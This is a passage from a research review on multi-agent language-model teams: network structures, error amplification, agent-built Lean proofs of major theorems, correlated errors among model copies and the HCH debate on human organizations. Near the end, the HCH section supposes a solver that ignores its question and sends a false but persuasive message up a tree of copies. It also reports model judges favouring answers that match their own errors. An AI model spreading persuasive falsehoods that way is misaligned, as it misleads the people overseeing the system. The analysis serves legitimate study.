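| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Relative changes can sound larger than the absolute changes they describe. The 80.8% gain in financial analysis raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70% loss in planning lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. Decentralized teams did best at web browsing, but their 9.2% gain was only about three percentage points. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was close to zero.

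Records of the agents' actions suggest why the results differ so much. When agents analyse a merger, one can read the news, another can read the company's official filings and a third can look at the effects on operations, all without waiting for one another. In the planning tasks, agents make objects in the video game Minecraft. A single agent can make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two assignments were unnecessary, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory, but they used part of a fixed budget.

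This seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that trees did far better than a lone model at crafting. But those recipes were seven to nine levels deep, and the model had learned in training when to delegate, whereas the teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to divide jobs that were hardly worth dividing.

Overall complexity does not predict which tasks suit a team of agents. Kim and colleagues gave each set of tasks a complexity score from 0 to 1, based on how hard the tasks were and how much each step depended on earlier ones. Teams gained the most on financial analysis, which scored 0.41, and lost the most on planning, which scored 0.42. The difference depended on whether agents could work on parts of the task at the same time.

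### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers as single agents, because single agents failed on about 53% of tasks overall.

The study uses two measures of error. The simpler one compares failure rates:

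task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time overall and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0% versus 53.4%). The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the other measure, which uses the text the agents produced to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Teams that check their members' work do better on both measures, but the difference is much smaller in final results than in estimated extra work.

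Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure for centralized teams to the coordinator, which can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. This explanation is plausible, but error amplification did not significantly predict performance when they controlled for other features of the teams.

The independent teams were also an unusually weak comparison. The final step did not involve voting or choosing the best answer, so these teams could not benefit from making several attempts the way nominal groups do in studies of human problem-solving. Isolated agents might have done much better with a good judge to choose among their answers.

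### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fit, its R² was 0.373, where 1 would mean perfect predictions and 0 would mean predictions no better than always guessing the average. A simpler formula using only ability, number of tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little.

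The formula was better at ranking the arrangements than at predicting their scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula based on ability alone. But the fit included other configurations with the same tasks and models, so we should expect the formula to do worse on an unfamiliar task.

A rule of thumb from this analysis is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The averages in the table mostly fit this rule, but there are exceptions. Decentralized teams improved performance on office work by 5.6%, although single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Centralized teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

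All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues report that newer models left out of the fit consistently did better in some arrangements than in others. If the 45% rule also holds for these models, then as models improve, teams will become less useful on any given task, and the tasks where they help most will be harder ones.

Teams and single agents had the same limit on steps, but teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) to match a single agent's performance. Hybrid teams needed the most tokens.

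### Debate and larger networks

The decentralized teams, whose agents debated in a dense network, did better than independent teams on financial analysis, web browsing, office work, fixing software and planning. Part of this advantage may come from how the independent teams combined their outputs, since debate at least lets agents compare their answers. Kim and colleagues cite research by Smit and colleagues in which debate did not reliably beat asking one model the same question several times and taking the most consistent answer.

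Hemmatian and colleagues list a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues in which moderately sparse networks of language models worked best. This resembles Fang and colleagues' result for semi-isolated subgroups, but a moderate number of links is unlikely to be best for every task. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the densest arrangement was best for web browsing and a wheel was best for financial analysis.

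Studies of larger networks have mixed results. Qian and colleagues found that irregular networks outperformed regular ones and that performance followed a logistic curve as teams grew, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Grötschla and colleagues found that larger groups had more trouble coordinating. These findings can both be true, because each additional agent adds another attempt at the problem but also more work to fit together with everyone else's. Kim and colleagues mention a review that found no universal pattern, so the curve from one set of tasks is a poor guide to how many agents another task needs.

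### Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2026, much larger teams of agents completed two of the biggest mathematical tasks that have been split into parts. They formalized known theorems, which means they wrote the proofs in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step.

The first was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced a complete formal proof in September. Its model Claude had written 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how dozens of agents shared the work. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform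 built around a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could use the graph to find unproved pieces that were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents did not interfere with each other's work.

This is a decomposition tree with a shared notebook. It suits mathematics because a formal statement specifies exactly what an agent has to prove and what others may assume. Two agents proving different lemmas need to talk only if one of the lemmas turns out to be false or useless for the larger proof. The children in the crossword example could not work this independently, because each one's answer limited the other's.

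In a second experiment, published in November, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 proved the theorem again without Prove2Me or guidance from a researcher. They received a list of 60 statements (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project. One agent was the lead and was told to divide the work among the other 999. Each agent wrote its proofs in its own copy of the files and then asked to merge them into a common version, where an automatic grader checked them. Agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first project and produced a proof a seventh as long.

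Formally, this was a wheel with the lead at the center and 999 helpers around it, and without the database the lead could easily have become saturated. If every helper had sent the lead one message an hour, one would have arrived every 3.6 seconds on average. The database let helpers find out what others were doing without asking the lead.

Lean's checks also kept errors from accumulating as the tree grew. If each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems had a 99.99% chance of being right without checks, mistakes were independent, and the final proof needed every theorem, the whole proof would have about a 5% chance of being right. With Lean, agents can build on one another's lemmas without having to trust their authors. Few other tasks have solutions that are nearly as demonstrable.

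The agents also did not have to invent the proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalizing a more modern proof, notes that the agents' version follows an account of the original argument published in 1995. Human mathematicians had therefore already found the main steps, and finding them is often the hardest part of splitting a problem.

### The classification of finite simple groups

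The second theorem lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The agents began with a plan based on the published papers. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have made the plan public in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. It divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Each task would average more than 100,000 lines, so the agents must have divided the work much further themselves.

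The plan also contained mistakes carried over from the papers. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious was a faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the team replaced that argument with a different one. A strict tree of isolated solvers would handle such a discovery badly, since the solver that finds a false step cannot see the plan that depends on it. In this project, Axiom's staff were directing the agents, and 虎嗅网 reports that the mathematicians Lyons and Solomon helped with the new argument.

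A separate project at Tsinghua University had formalized four of the theorems behind the classification by August 2026. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that this work contained 30,298 mathematical statements with 186,187 dependencies between them. A tree with that many statements would have only 30,297 dependencies. The proof has many more because mathematicians use the same lemma in many places, and the system proved each shared result only once.

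The Tsinghua system ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes one at a time if they could affect the whole project. This prevents errors such as two agents unknowingly making the same change. The system worked 4.2 times as fast as it did without parallel work.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the original author meant, though, so a correct proof may prove a different statement. The Tsinghua project therefore had its translations reviewed independently, and the system stopped for human input when something was in doubt.

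### Why the proofs cannot settle which network is best

The second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was shorter than the first and took less time, but we cannot credit the network for this because several other things also changed. The second team used a newer model and different tools, had many times more agents, and started with 47 lemmas that the first team had to prove. Any of these differences could explain part of the improvement.

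The number of agents can also affect results for reasons unrelated to communication. Before the agents had separate virtual machines, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents because a shared computer ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Someone who looked only at the success rates might have blamed the size of the network.

The failed attempts before Prove2Me are the closest thing to a comparison of structures. They suggest that a large team needs a shared record of completed and remaining work. But the platform changed several things at once, including how agents chose tasks and stored files. The second team then succeeded with an ordinary database, so the record itself may matter more than its form.

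The Tsinghua figure of 4.2 comes from a comparison of parallel and sequential work, not of different patterns of links. Axiom published one successful run and no comparison with a differently organized team.

A better test would give the same model the same list of statements several times and change only whether helpers could read each other's notes. The second Fermat run used about two billion tokens, so researchers would probably have to start with a smaller theorem.

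## Whether findings about people hold for copies of one model

The sixteen language models in the oil game used the same eight networks as Mason and Watts's participants, but they copied each other more and ended up closer together. Many explanations of the human results depend on things people do, such as getting bored, misunderstanding each other or preferring that somebody else explore. A human finding should carry over to copies of a model only if its cause is also present among the copies. A copy is a separate run of the same model, with its own prompt and access to only the messages it receives. Copies can give different answers to the same prompt because model output is partly random.

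### Reading, writing and getting organized

Although a model reads much faster than a person, it can still become saturated as a hub because it can only hold a limited amount of text in its context. Suppose it can hold a million tokens and each message has 2,000, so it has room for 500 messages. If each member of a wheel with n members has one message for each of the others, the hub receives (n − 1)² messages, so the group can have at most 23 members. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that an AI hub would handle more traffic than a human one and therefore make a group agree sooner, which could hurt performance on rugged problems.

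Messages also take time or money. In Leavitt's experiment, people spent most of each trial writing and passing cards. Copies write quickly, but somebody pays for every token they write and again for each copy that reads it. If each of 16 copies writes one 500-token message and sends it to every copy it is linked to, they write 8,000 tokens in total and read 120,000 in an all-channel network or 16,000 in a circle. Some of this reading may be unnecessary, since Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers could remove many of the agents' messages with little loss.

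Getting organized should be much easier for copies of one model than for people. Burgess's groups needed hundreds of problems to learn to use their networks, whereas a designer can write one plan and put it in every copy's prompt. Most of the early difference between the circle and the wheel should then disappear. But without a plan, copies do not reliably organize themselves, as their identical first moves on the oil map showed.

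### Morale, incentives and skills

The outer members of Leavitt's wheel networks disliked their jobs, and reviewers thought that boredom made people in these positions slower and less accurate. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, every round was a separate call to the model, and the only record of earlier rounds was a list of points and scores, so boredom could not build up. This may not hold for agents that keep long records of their own work, which the experiment did not test.

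Copies share a goal only if their instructions or rewards give them the same one. In the oil game, the prompt told each copy to maximize its own total, so exploring was still a sacrifice for the benefit of others. A designer could instead tell each copy to maximize the group's total. Companies try this with people through shared bonuses, but an employee may still care more about a promotion.

Differences in skill are harder to create. Telling one copy that it is a lawyer and another that it is an engineer may change what they pay attention to, but both had the same training. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, collaboration worked because agents with different skills could see different solutions. Copies can get a similar benefit if they have different documents or tools, or have already worked on different parts of the problem.

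### Starting points and conformity

Independent starting points matter because isolation preserves differences between members but cannot create them. In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, a group gets stuck if its three isolated pairs all choose the same one of the two lines of research. This happens in a quarter of groups if the pairs choose at random, but in about 73% (0.9³ + 0.1³) if the pairs consist of copies of one model that choose a particular line 90% of the time.

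A group also stays varied when its members sometimes ignore a neighbour who is doing better. People did this fairly often in the oil game, and the language models did it less. Groups of models that copied more were only slightly more likely to find the best region, with a correlation of 0.27.

Telling copies to be more independent may not stop them from conforming. Hemmatian and colleagues describe research by Baltaji and colleagues in which agents dropped correct answers to match the majority, and an instruction to defend their own position could make this worse. Hiding the others' answers until each copy has written its own is probably safer, because it does not depend on the copy's ability to resist their influence.

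### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose n members each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has variance v, and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of their average is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent members would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
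|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many members there are. The formula assumes that all members' estimates vary equally and that every pair has the same correlation. It also measures only how much the average varies, so the correlations would not show if everyone's estimate were 10% too high every time.

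For questions with right and wrong answers, r measures how strongly members tend to be wrong on the same questions. Runs of one model on one question are independent draws from the same distribution of answers. Their errors are correlated across questions because all runs have the same chance of being wrong on a given question, and that chance can vary from question to question.

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. Model A has a 70% chance of being right on every question. Model B has a 90% chance on three quarters of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Each model answers every question 15 times, and its majority answer is taken as final.

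| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between runs | 0 | 0.57 |
| Effective number of runs | 15 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy of one run | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 95% | 75% |
| Questions with at least one right answer | Almost 100% | 95% |

All of model A's errors are random, so sampling it repeatedly and taking a vote removes most of them. Model B is biased towards a wrong answer on a quarter of the questions, and on those questions more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win.

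The last row applies to tasks with demonstrable answers. If a reliable test can recognize a right answer, a single success is enough, so model B solves 95% of the questions instead of 75%. Lorge and Solomon used the same baseline for groups of people, but their formula assumes independent members. With a 70% success rate, it would predict almost 100% for both models.

Copies that judge other people's answers can look redundant when they agree because they are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore computes the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers.

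### How alike the errors are

The closest evidence on copies of one model comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, they had three small open models answer school mathematics problems up to 32 times each. Correlations between runs ranged from about 0.45 to 0.59. One model was right 79.2% of the time on a single run and 81.9% when 32 runs voted. If the runs had been independent with the same average accuracy, the majority would almost never have been wrong. Correlation limited the loss from voting for another model, which was right only about 43% of the time on a single run. Its vote scored 42.4%, whereas a vote of independent runs would have scored 20.6%.

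Other studies combined different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kinds of questions with 32 models. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations, differing in model family or prompt, on e-commerce labels.

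| | Members | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 32 runs of one model | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 2.6 |

A panel with an effective number near two can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its judges, although most of them added very little.

People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same questions would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. The true correlations are probably higher. Kohli simulated each panel by drawing answers at random from 100 people's pooled answers, and treated the majority answer of those people as the right one, so a mistake shared by most of them would count as correct. Colleagues with the same training might also be more alike than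 random strangers.

When language models get the same question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Neither figure includes a comparison with people, who also share tempting mistakes, such as answering "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

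Consistent answers can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from two companies on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. The models were highly confident in many of these shared mistakes, but the sample is too small to estimate how common such errors are.

The evidence on open-ended work is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended prompts and reported that answers were strongly similar, whether they came from the same model or different ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common anyway. When they compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still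 passed the original threshold for high similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond this baseline. In new samples from 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time mentioned a river, but people have also used this metaphor since ancient times, and neither study measured how often they choose it.

### Attempts to make members differ

The easiest remedy is to vary the prompt. Yu and colleagues gave each of eight runs a different kind of instruction, such as solving a problem with algebra or by estimation. Across five models and 12 sets of tasks, this lowered the correlation between runs in 55 of 60 combinations of model and task set, by 16% on average. That added only 0.29 effective votes, and accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. Kohli found no benefit from rewording the question, reversing the order of the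 answers or adding randomness. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

Assigning roles may diversify a model's ideas more than its judgments. In one prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues asked the model to answer as a poet known for startling images. The share of classifiable metaphors that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the metaphors.

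Results for groups of different models are inconsistent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, 21 judges would provide 1.8 effective votes if they came from the same family and 2.7 if they came from different ones. In Kohli's panel, the difference between families was much smaller, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Choosing one model per family even lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93, because the best models failed on the same hard questions.

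Li and colleagues had more success by choosing members for how they differed. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two, removing models that made much the same mistakes as each other and adding ones ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The method requires questions with known answers, and anyone who has many of these could also use them to find the best single model.

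Giving copies different information addresses the cause more directly, since a copy that has read the contract can correct a false belief that all the others share, but none of these studies tested this. A reliable way to check answers would also help a lot. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model was right 90.5% of the time, but at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

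### The dispute about human organizations

In a 2022 essay, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that human organizations are evidence against solving hard problems with large trees such as HCH, in which a person consults copies of themselves. Wentworth wrote that anyone who has worked at a company knows people are bad at splitting problems, and that bureaucracies work badly because coordination is scarce, even though most bureaucrats honestly try to help. The essay also cited Ought's Relay trial. One participant reported that people spent their turns catching up until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle. Wentworth described the essay as deliberately one-sided.

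Wei Dai, who has also written about AI alignment, replied that HCH differs from a company in two ways. Its members have the same values, and extra labour is nearly free, so HCH could add coordinators. Economic theories of why firms exist and why they waste effort depend on people having different interests. Wei Dai was skeptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth had not explained why the problems of human organizations would persist despite these differences.

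Wentworth answered that a group with a single goal still has to work out which contributions helped. This problem, known as credit assignment, is usually discussed in terms of incentives, but people can also learn from a price how much something is worth to others. Wei Dai replied that everyone in existing organizations has an incentive to exaggerate their own contribution, and asked how experience with those organizations could show that the problem would remain without that incentive. Wentworth pointed to startups of about 20 people who mostly did not try to claim undue credit but still had plenty of coordination problems.

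The simulation by Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne supports Wentworth on this point. Two cooks can oversalt a dish even though they share a goal and have no reason to lie, because neither knows what the other is about to do. Anthropic's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem are better evidence because they involved real agents working on a shared task. The agents lost track of the project until they had a common record of it. But that fix was fairly simple, which suggests that some coordination problems are much easier to solve among copies than in a company.

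Wei Dai's claim about labour is true of effort but not of independent judgment. A thousand copies can prove a thousand lemmas, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their votes provide only about as much information as two independent votes. Extra coordinators also have to read each other's reports. Wentworth accepted another argument for copies, that preparing all of them to follow an elaborate procedure takes a designer no more work than preparing one, but wanted somebody to test it.

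Wentworth's other argument was about messages that spread because they are persuasive. A solver deep in a tree might ignore its question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is convincing, each parent passes it on, whether or not it is true. Suppose every solver asks ten subquestions and the tree has nine levels below the top, which puts a billion solvers at the bottom. Suppose also that one in a thousand produces a false but persuasive message, and that every parent on the way up has the same independent chance of being convinced.

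| Chance that a parent passes the message on | Messages expected to reach the top |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 20 |

Small differences in judgment thus determine whether a large tree filters out such messages or collects them. Copies make this worse because their judgments are not independent. If a fifth of the messages convince the model every time, about 200,000 could pass all nine checks, and the parents would have to choose among them. Consistent with this, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own mistakes and overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company.

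No experiment has measured this kind of selection in a large tree. Outside checks should limit it, since Lean rejects an invalid proof however persuasive the explanation is. Wentworth was also more optimistic about trees that could run experiments. The formal proofs show that large decompositions can work with outside checks, so experience with companies does not rule them out. That experience is more relevant to business strategy or research planning, where answers are harder to check.

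### Which findings should carry over

The table sorts the main human findings by whether their causes exist among copies.

| Finding about people | For copies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hub with too many messages slows the group | Likely to transfer | Models also have limited room for text, though the limit is higher |
| Groups do well when members can prove an answer | Likely to transfer | A reliable check works whoever found the answer |
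| Simultaneous changes to dependent parts cause errors | Likely to transfer | The cause is missing information, not motivation |
| Circles are slow because members must get organized | Likely to fail | A designer can give every copy the same plan |
| Dull positions reduce effort | Likely to fail | Separate calls give boredom no time to develop |
| Members contribute different skills | Likely to fail | Copies have the same training, unless they get different tools or information |
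| Sparse networks help on rugged problems | Untested in dense networks | The oil game gave every copy exactly three links |
| Breaks from contact produce better solutions | Untested | Copies may return from a break with the same idea |
| People do better when they choose whom to follow | Untested | Copies may be equally accurate, which leaves no expert to follow |

The results for breaks would be fairly easy to test on copies of one model. Researchers could repeat the route experiment by Bernstein and colleagues with groups of three copies, and give half the groups different starting routes. If breaks helped only those groups, the copies' lack of variety would be the likely reason breaks didn't help the others.
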